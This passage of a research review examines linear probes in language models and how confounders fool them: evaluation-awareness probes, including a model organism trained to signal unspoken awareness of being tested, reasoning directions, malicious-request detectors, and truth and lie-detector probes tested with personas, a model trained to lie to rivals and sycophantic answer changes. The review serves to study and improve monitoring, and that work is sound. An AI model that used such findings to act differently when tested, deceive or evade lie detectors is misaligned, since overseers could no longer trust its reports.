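They are more optimistic about a second dataset, which has 400 questions on whether a model is currently under its developers' oversight. They rewrote the prompts in several ways, which cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. A logistic-regression probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. They conclude that the rewriting damaged the model's answers but not its representation.

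Each of the three rewrites in this comparison keeps the original prompts and adds the same text to all of them, such as a demand for a particular answer format or a statement that the AI is being tested. The original differences between the two groups remain, so a probe that had learned each group's style would also still work. A difference-in-means probe stayed near chance on these prompts, and Nayan and colleagues take this to rule out leakage from particular items. It doesn't rule out recognition of the groups' style, because a logistic-regression probe can use a small but consistent difference that a difference-in-means probe misses when other variation is larger.

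There is a more basic objection to all of these labels, which is that the source of a prompt does not reveal whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to obtain a label for each prompt instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed that it was being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The symbol appeared at very different rates across datasets:

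| Dataset | Label by source | Answers with the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Evaluation | 99.9% |
| MMLU | Evaluation | 99.7% |
| BBH | Evaluation | 63.2% |
| WildChat | Deployment | 14.8% |
| HarmBench | Evaluation | 5.0% |
| IFEval | Evaluation | 2.8% |

If the symbol is even roughly accurate, the source labels for nearly all of HarmBench and IFEval don't match what the model recognised. The HarmBench figure also makes it less likely that the 0% in Devbunova's test was a failure of the probes.

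The symbol may partly reflect format too, because for the later stages of training the researchers kept benchmark answers that contained it and chat answers that did not. But format doesn't fully explain it, since telling the model that the conversation was an evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3% with the benchmark's prompts unchanged.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol, and none did so reliably. They had built the probes on the model before its special training. This kept the probes from learning what the symbol means, but it may also have made them less accurate if the training changed the activations.

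### Reasoning and factual recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction at a given layer governs the balance between reasoning through a problem and recalling something similar from the training data. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between questions that require reasoning and questions that require memory, using the last token of each question.

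Most labels came from whole benchmarks. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counted as reasoning, and so did MGSM, which translates such problems into ten other languages. PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things, counted as memory, along with the humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. For these datasets, recognising the source, or just whether a question is mathematical, is enough to get every label right.

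MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, supplied examples of both classes, so its source alone cannot separate them. Here Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o give each question a reasoning score between 0 and 1 and split the questions at 0.5. The scoring instructions matter a good deal. They told GPT-4o to:

- add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values or percentages;
- add 0.3 for each calculation step;
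- add 0.2 if the question requires unit conversions;
- subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks.

A question that contains a number starts at the threshold, and a single calculation raises its score to 0.8. The description of the scale mentions deduction, but none of the listed points gives credit for deduction without calculation. It also places inference from humanities knowledge at the memory end. In one worked example, a legal question about a building owner's liability is described as needing several steps of reasoning but scored 0.35, which puts it in the memory class. "Quantitative question" might be a more accurate name for the resulting label.

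This affects how much weight to give the paper's strongest-looking result. Across MMLU-Pro questions, the projection score and GPT-4o's reasoning score had a rank correlation of 0.840 in one model and 0.752 in another. These correlations provide more information than a two-way split could, but a direction that tracked the amount of arithmetic in a question would also correlate well with a score based largely on numbers and calculation steps. The figures also combine both classes, a problem discussed in the section on graded scores.

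Hong and colleagues argue that the direction is not superficial, because it separates the classes in English and Chinese and in multiple-choice and open questions. This is decent evidence that it doesn't track language or answer format. But the direction could still track subject matter, since the questions labelled as reasoning are heavily mathematical in every language and format.

### Surface baselines for the reasoning direction

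In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a study of Qwen3-0.6B, Nabi measured how well simple properties of a prompt's text predict which benchmark it came from. Nabi first compared MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, with PopQA. Prompt length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994, so a probe could separate them almost perfectly by representing only length.

Matching each problem with a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples. Nabi therefore added GSM8K and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and sampled 200 reasoning examples and 200 factual ones from all four sources so that the two classes had similar numbers of prompts in each length range. Nabi calls the second class "factual recall" rather than "memorization", because a model may also answer a factual question by inference.

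| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, before matching | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Length only, after matching | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Word counts, after matching | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Difference in means, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Full linear probe, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.488 | 0.482 |

The matching removed most of the advantage from length but very little of the advantage from vocabulary. The word-count classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a prompt, with less weight on common words, and it still misclassified only 16 of the 400 prompts, while the direction misclassified one. At the first layer, the direction's AUROC was about 0.992, practically the same as the word-count classifier's.

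The direction could track vocabulary or reasoning, and either could give the same AUROC on these 400 prompts. Mathematics problems and trivia questions are so different that almost any sensible summary of the text will separate them, so we can't tell from the data which property the direction tracks. Nabi accepts this and claims only that the direction separates the two groups of tasks.

Another of the paper's arguments is less convincing. A single direction did as well as a probe with access to all 1,024 numbers in the activation. Nabi takes this as evidence against several properties, such as length, topic and format, being encoded separately, because the full probe should then have combined them and done better. But the difference in means already combines them. In the model of politeness and length, $v$ was the sum of a term for each property, so projecting onto $v$ used both. The full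 probe also had no room to do better, because a single direction had already reached 1.000.

### The same labels after reinforcement learning

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a direction like this to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They computed the direction from much the same benchmarks as Hong and colleagues, plus some problems from the MATH dataset. During training, an answer on the reasoning side of the direction earned a bonus if it differed from the other answers on that side. An answer on the memory side lost more reward the further it was from the reasoning-side answers. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems at the first attempt, compared with 64.6% under the ordinary method.

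Xia and colleagues computed the direction once, before training, and kept it fixed. They reasoned that a penalty on moving too far from the original model would preserve the layout of its activations. Nabi examined this assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The comparison used the same 400 prompts and two measures. One is the cosine similarity between the direction computed before training and the direction computed afresh afterwards. The other ignores the labels and measures how far the activations themselves have turned:

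$$\mathrm{drift}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{before}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{after}}(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. Drift is 0 if every activation keeps its direction, and 1 if the old and new activations are perpendicular on average.

The cosine similarity between the old and new mean-difference directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 in the middle of the network. Probe weights gave almost the same average. Drift rose from 0.01 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last. Yet the best layer's AUROC was still 1.000 after training, and accuracy had fallen only from 0.998 to 0.995.

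Nabi concludes that the information survived while its geometry changed. This is right if "information" means whatever separates these two groups of prompts, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a representation of reasoning survived. To see why, let $u$ be the effect of reasoning on the activations and $w$ the effect of mathematical vocabulary, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Suppose that both properties match every label before training, and that training then removes the reasoning term completely:

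$$v_{\text{before}} = 2u + 2w \qquad\qquad v_{\text{after}} = 2w$$

Without noise, the AUROC is 1 both before and after, because vocabulary alone separates the classes. The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.71, higher than the 0.45 that Nabi measured. So the concept could vanish without changing the AUROC, and the two directions would still look related.

Word counts alone separate the groups of prompts with an AUROC of 0.991, so any version of the network that still registers vocabulary should separate them too. We would therefore expect the network's AUROC to stay near 1 through training, whatever happened to its reasoning.

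The low cosine similarity is not evidence that the concept changed, either. If training rotated all the activations together, the direction would turn with them and every relationship between activations would stay the same. The label-free drift suggests that much of the change was general. Nabi did not compare the reasoning direction with directions for unrelated properties, so we can't tell whether it turned more than they did. A cosine similarity of 0.45 is also far from unrelated, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.03 in magnitude.

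The most important test of a fixed direction is to score the new activations with the old direction, but Nabi scored each direction only on the version of the model it came from. If the old direction still separated the groups after training, keeping it fixed would be reasonable despite the rotation. If it didn't, the bonus would increasingly go to the wrong answers. Nabi's comparison can't settle this for Xia and colleagues' method in any case, because the public model was trained differently, with unknown settings that perhaps included a weaker penalty on moving away from the original.

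### Malicious requests

Detectors of malicious requests are usually trained on separate datasets of harmful and ordinary prompts, so here too a prompt's source often reveals its label. As described in the previous section, the probes in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged harmless prompts that contained trigger words. The study also tested them on prompts from new sources and on harmless versions of malicious prompts.

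The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had trained on. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% on the same task. The researchers then trained probes with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless class and one of two malicious datasets as the other, and tested them on three unseen datasets. The paper reports accuracy, but each unseen dataset has only one label, so it is more informative to convert the figures into the share of prompts that the probe flagged as malicious. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were:

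| Malicious training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The probe in the first row misses most malicious prompts, but it flags them two to three times as often as harmless ones, so it learned something that carries over. The probe in the second row hardly distinguishes HarmBench from Dolly. In a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions was 99.4% accurate on familiar sources, but it flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts and none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench.

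To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

The table's caption says that the probes kept a high accuracy on the cleaned prompts, but the accuracies in the table are low. The paper's discussion makes clear that "harmless" was the correct answer for these prompts, so the probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of them. If the prompts had kept their "malicious" label, a low accuracy would instead mean that the probes had rightly stopped flagging them. But accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, which would make no sense if the correct answer were "malicious".

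Comparing the three conditions gives a rough idea of what the probes respond to. The Llama probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench flagged almost all the original AdvBench prompts, 79% of the cleaned ones, and 4% of the cleaned and paraphrased ones. Removing the harmful content therefore lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points, and paraphrasing the harmless version lowered it by another 75.

In this test, the source's typical phrasing clearly mattered more than the content, though the content may have mattered somewhat. How much each mattered is uncertain because the cleaning instructions asked for words that sounded or looked like the originals, which produced some odd sentences that the probe may have handled badly. The test also includes only three of the four combinations of content and phrasing, so it cannot show how much harmful content contributes once the phrasing has changed.

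The researchers suggest that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes fail to detect this understanding. Asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three models were right at least 96.5% of the time on two malicious and two harmless datasets. But these were the original prompts, on which a classifier based on word counts also does well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a much better test.

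### Holding out a whole dataset

To measure how much of this failure comes from training on a single malicious source, Fomin trained probes on all but one of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources. Across four models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

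An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, and probes trained on many sources did better on unseen data than those trained on one. Each probe was trained on every dataset except the one it was tested on, and the probes flagged 91% of AdvBench, 43% of HarmBench and 0.4% of Dolly. Some of the improvement may come from similar training data, since the probe tested on AdvBench had trained on HarmBench and vice versa. Training on many sources may also make a probe rely on something more general.

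Single-label datasets are only part of the explanation. One of Fomin's datasets is half malicious and half harmless, so recognising it doesn't help a probe predict the label. Yet a probe trained on part of it classified 94.5% of its remaining prompts correctly, compared with 69.1% for a probe trained without it. The dataset must have had regularities of its own that predicted the label but did not carry over to other datasets. Balancing the labels within each source therefore does not necessarily prevent labelling artefacts.

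Removing information about the source from the activations doesn't seem possible either. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets and retrained the probes. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points on average, though it should have improved or stayed the same if those directions had carried only information about the source. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect of removing the dataset directions ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with what makes its prompts malicious.

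## Directions for truth and lying

Factual statements avoid some of the artefacts that come from using whole benchmarks as labels. Changing one word makes "The city of Paris is in France" false, so true and false examples can share a source, format and length. Partly for this reason, researchers have tested truth directions against particular confounders more closely than they have tested directions for most other concepts. The tests matter because developers want to use truth directions as lie detectors, to flag answers that contradict what the model internally represents as true.

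### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied the LLaMA-2 models with sets of short statements, each set keeping to one template and topic. Some statements placed a city in a country, some translated a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers. This leaves a confounder, because true statements also tend to be more probable text.

Marks and Tegmark used two checks to test whether a direction tracks truth or only probable text. One was a dataset of nonfactual text that ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The other was negation, which reverses the usual relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, although France makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for the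 city statements and −0.63 for their negations, so a direction that tracked only probable text would tend to rank false negated statements above true ones.

Wording does not explain most of their results either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. Trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, this classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, while the probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored 0.97. But the probes transferred much worse from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.07 is close to a complete reversal. The 13-billion-parameter model's direction may have tracked something like whether the bigger number comes first, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller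 than" statement false.

Negation caused a similar failure. Levinstein and Herrmann had found in 2023 that truth probes may not generalise to negated statements, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this to a second direction. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their model, which *Social Priors* (2026) also uses, the activation for a statement on topic $i$ is

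$$h = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth flips under negation. On affirmative statements alone, the difference in means is $2(t_G + t_P)$. Projecting a negated statement onto it leaves a truth-dependent part of

$$2\tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If the two directions have the same length, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this two-dimensional structure that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

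Later work found that this success depends on further conditions. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction for factual truth appears early in the network but separates from polarity only in the middle layers, while a direction for arithmetic truth keeps developing into the late layers. Instructing the model to assess correctness also changes the directions. Transfer can fall to chance when judging a statement requires counting over a list of more than two items, even if the model knows the facts involved.

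### Role-play and the shared-persona test

A lie detector has to work on a model's own answers, and a model can answer in character. If a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it would normally say but agrees with the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing probes follow the model's normal answers or the character's beliefs. It uses prompts for 15 personas that deny facts: five from the real world, such as an astrologer; five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts name the persona without telling the model how to answer.

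Three chat models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the default assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model and then the first author checked that the assistant's answer was correct and the persona's answer was wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which they define as what the assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

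In this data, the persona's prompt comes before every false answer and no true answer, so a probe could get every label right by detecting the prompt. The shared-persona condition prevents this by putting both the true and false answers after the prompt. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction to play the persona.

To examine these influences separately, von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets in which truth is anti-correlated with one possible confounder:

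- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which a wrong answer earns a point. After several rounds of mostly wrong answers, the wrong answer to the next question is more probable than the right one in every test item.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. Other items swap the brackets, so their shape alone does not predict the label.

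The researchers tested eight earlier probes. One was trained on the truth of city and translation statements, both affirmative and negated. Two came from facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The others used characters with a reason to deceive, a follow-up question ("Did you lie?"), nearly 130,000 answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt, and two single questions answered with "yes" and "no". Von Klinski and colleagues also adapted the statement probe to a chat format and trained a new probe of their own, described below. On Llama 3.3 70B, a selection of these probes had the following AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones:

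| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
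| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With their own prompts, most of the probes look like decent lie detectors. Under the shared persona, the "Did you lie?" probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe reached 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, so the unnatural pairing of prompt and answer does not explain the drop.

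On compliance, every earlier probe but one ranked most of the pairs backwards. The exception, which came from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. But it seems to point the wrong way in general, since it scored 0.196 on the models' own answers and 0.000 on persona belief.

### What a reversed score means

A probe could score near 0 on the compliance test even if truth influenced it nearly as much as compliance did. As in the earlier model of politeness and length, a probe can respond to two properties, and the one with more influence decides the ranking when they disagree. Truth and compliance disagree on every item of this test.

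By the same reasoning, a probe with a perfect score could still depend heavily on compliance. A crossed design, like the one Devbunova used for evaluation awareness, would let researchers estimate both influences.

The dominant confounder also depends on the model. The chat-format statement probe, trained on the same data each time, scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama 3.3, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama 3.3 but 0.989 in Gemma 3. So a probe that passes on one model may well fail on another.

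What counts as failure is also open to some dispute. The shared persona would reject every true answer, so an AUROC of 0.328 for truth is an AUROC of 0.672 for the persona's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads a false answer sees the same content whether or not the model was in character. Their definition is reasonable for a monitor of false content, but someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive might prefer a probe that doesn't react to open role-play.

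### Retraining with truth and compliance opposed

The new probe extends the chat-format statement probe with questions that come with instructions to answer falsely. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label them by factual correctness. The model assigns over 99% probability to the instructed wrong answer, so in these examples the false answer is both the more likely one and the one that follows instructions.

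This addition raised the AUROC on compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and on the shared persona from 0.885 to 0.976. The new probe also includes a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did about as well (0.975 under the shared persona), so the gain probably comes from the opposed instructions. The plain-text probe did poorly because the activation was taken at the last token of the statement. Taking it at the token that ends the model's turn raised the probe's score with the models' own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900.

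As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect compliance score is unsurprising because they trained the probe on a very similar kind of conflict. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contain no personas. The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC under the shared persona was 0.892 in Llama 3.3 and 0.693 in Gemma 3.

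The Gemma 4 results are a reason not to rely on a fixed list of confounders. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, persona belief and the models' own answers, and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders remain to be identified. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, so that a flat-earther who has just described a round Earth counts this as a lie. The Nora test might miss this, because its prompt describes a belief without requiring the model to speak as someone who holds it.

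### Truth and the prescribed answer

A simple game shows how a probe can reverse even when its training labels are correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses prompts that give the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Two letters, newly chosen for each trial, stand for the two values, so no letter always means "1".

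If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label. The probe could track either. With rivals the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score was not evidence that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

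The 1.000 should be interpreted cautiously, though, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as well as less ambiguous ones. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may detect a copy of the input rather than the model's own representation of what is true. Ambiguous labels also do not always cause a reversal. When a model gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probe still scored 0.815 in Llama and 0.969 in Mistral.

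Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can make the conditions appear to differ. With one system prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on trials with rivals, while a probe trained on a reference prompt and kept fixed scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies.

### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

All of these tests treat likelihood or the expected answer as contaminating a truth direction. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the model's own probabilities for its answers organise the directions for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering.

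A model can reach one answer through many different texts. Yu and colleagues call all the texts that end in the same answer its answer basin, and the total probability of those texts its mass:

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)\,=\,a} P(y\mid q)$$

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 100 times, giving 12 sixty times, 14 twenty-five times and 15 fifteen times. The estimated answer masses are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, however differently the solutions are worded. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the model's probabilities for the option letters and averaged its scores over different orders of the options. Answer mass therefore differs from the probability of one particular text, which Marks and Tegmark tested.

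The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, one direction should show how concentrated the answers are, measured by the sum of the squared masses (0.445 in the example). After an answer, another direction $w$ should rank the answers to a question by mass:

$$\log\frac{m_q(a)}{m_q(b)} \cdot w^\top\left[\bar h_q(a) - \bar h_q(b)\right] > 0$$

Here $\bar h_q(a)$ is the average activation at the end of answer $a$. The product is positive when the answer with more mass also has the higher score.

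The evidence for the first part is moderate. Linear probes correctly rank pairs of questions by concentration 63–78% of the time, across four models and three benchmarks. Most of the argument about concepts depends on the second part.

### Training sets that oppose correctness and mass

Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so ordinary training data cannot separate correctness from mass. Yu and colleagues therefore built two training sets from pairs of answers. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the aligned set and much less in the conflict set. They labeled both sets by correctness.

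The model of concept and confounder predicts what should happen. Let $u$ be the effect of an answer being correct and $w$ the effect of it having more mass. The average differences between correct and wrong answers are

$$v_{\text{aligned}} = 2u + 2w \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conflict}} = 2u - 2w$$

If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and $w$ is longer, the conflict direction will score wrong answers higher than correct ones on ordinary questions, where the correct answer has more mass.

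The researchers compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average log probability per token. On the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Challenge (science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety), the aligned probe beat this baseline and the conflict probe fell below it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. All the labels were correct, so correct labels don't guarantee a direction that tracks correctness. But falling below the baseline is a weaker result than a full reversal, because a probe can do so and still beat guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the baseline chose the right answer 50% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

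The effect was smaller on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write 128 solutions to each problem, and counted how often the solution the probe scored highest was correct. It was correct 78.7% of the time after aligned training and 70.7% after conflict training, a difference of 15 of the 188 test problems. A randomly chosen solution would also often be correct if most of the 128 were, so the 70.7% alone does not show that the conflict probe still scored correct solutions higher.

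Another experiment removed correct answers from training altogether. For each of 100 questions, the researchers took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass, and trained a probe to rank the first above the second. They then counted how often its top choice on new ARC-Challenge questions was correct:

| Model | Answer-text probability | Mass probe, large gaps | Mass probe, wrong answers only |
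|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

The probes that scored 78.0% and 79.4% both learned from the order of masses, so neither was trained on correctness. They differed only in that the large-gap probe's training data also included correct answers. The comparison shows that a probe can learn to choose correct answers without training data that contrasts them with incorrect ones. This would be unsurprising if the probe has learned which answer the model prefers, because the preferred answer is usually correct on these questions.

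A more basic problem is that wrong answers also differ in plausibility. The wrong answer to which the model assigns more probability is presumably closer to what the model represents as true, so a probe that tracked this representation of truth could produce the same results.

### A steering vector that reverses

Yu and colleagues also tested steering in Gemma-3-4B on BBQ and SafetyBench. They averaged the activation differences between correct and wrong answers and added this vector while the model scored the options. On questions where the correct answer was already more probable, the vector raised its log probability more than the wrong answer's. The same vector raised the wrong answer's log probability more on questions where the wrong answer was already more probable.

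If the vector had encoded only correctness, it should have favoured the correct answer both times. But the researchers built it only from questions on which correctness and mass agreed. It therefore corresponds to $2u + 2w$, and we would expect it to contain mass. They did not run the same steering test with a vector built from conflict questions.

They did compare the directions of vectors from the two sources in a two-dimensional projection, where the aligned and conflict vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as the formulas predict when $u$ is small. But they chose the projection to show the largest variation in these same data, so it would hide any similarities in the other dimensions.

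Reversal under steering could also occur without a representation of mass, because an intervention that made the model's most likely output even more likely would have the same effect. A later section covers the general limits of steering evidence.

### Does answer mass explain truth directions?

The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on opposed instructions looks like a counterexample. It scored 1.000 on the likelihood test in Llama 3.3, where the false answer was always more probable. For yes-or-no answers, the text's probability is nearly the same as the answer's mass, so a direction that tracked mass in that context should have scored close to 0.

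The likelihood test is weaker than it looks, though. In the example von Klinski and colleagues give, each question comes with a line labelled "Factual assessment" that states the correct answer. A probe could pass by detecting whether the model's answer matches that line. The shared-persona test has no such line, and the persona's false answer is the one the model gives in that context. The probe's score of 0.976 on that test is therefore much better evidence that it doesn't track how probable an answer is under the current prompt.

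A probe can be independent of probability mass without being trained on opposed instructions. The chat-format statement probe had no such training, but in Llama 3.3 it also scored 1.000 on likelihood and 0.885 under the shared persona. Its training data did include negated statements, which partly separate truth from probable text. But in Gemma 4, a probe trained the same way scored 0.215 under the shared persona, so this training does not reliably make a probe independent of probability mass.

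These results are still consistent with a version of the mass hypothesis. Von Klinski and colleagues defined the default belief as what the assistant consistently says, and dropped every question that the assistant got wrong. In their data, the true answer is therefore always the one with the most probability mass under the assistant's prompt. A probe could get a perfect score by tracking that answer and ignoring the persona's. Their tests distinguish truth from probability in the current context, but they can't distinguish it from probability in the assistant's default context.

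On Yu and colleagues' conflict questions, the model prefers a wrong answer without being told to lie. In many of these cases it probably doesn't know the right answer, and then no direction in its activations could track truth. A probe that tracked the model's sincere belief would also follow probability mass on these questions. The result is therefore strong evidence that the directions don't represent correctness according to the dataset, but fairly weak evidence that they don't represent what the model takes to be correct.

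The studies also used different models and questions, which could matter. Yu and colleagues mostly used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and asked them exam questions. Von Klinski and colleagues used chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and asked mostly about simple facts. Larger models had a more general notion of truth in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, and assistant training may create a distinction, absent in base models, between a default belief and a role.

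The results suggest that mass in the current context explains many directions trained the usual way, but not all truth directions. The best test of the remaining ones would use questions that a model usually gets wrong even though it has demonstrably learned the answer. For example, it might repeat a popular misconception but correct it when asked to check. If the retrained probe ranked the correct answer higher on these questions, it would be tracking something beyond the model's usual answer.

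Other studies support parts of both accounts. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truthfulness probe on the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and applied it after the user spoke again. The probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept, which fits the account based on current answers. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe separating false claims believed by people of a past era from other false claims was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. Truth and plausibility to a persona therefore seem to have different directions in that study, although it acknowledges that its truth probe may itself track coherence or likelihood.

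We might also expect a network to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising that the last few statements were false helps to predict the next one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. The transformer first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction. Such a direction would arise from learning to predict text, but it would not measure how much probability the network assigns to an answer.

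### General and domain-specific truth directions

If confounders differ between datasets, a truth probe should transfer to some kinds of statements and fail on others. Researchers have disagreed about whether such failures mean models have several unrelated notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that a model has both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one dataset usually finds a mixture of them.

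One study trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two other datasets. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they violated what the user expected.

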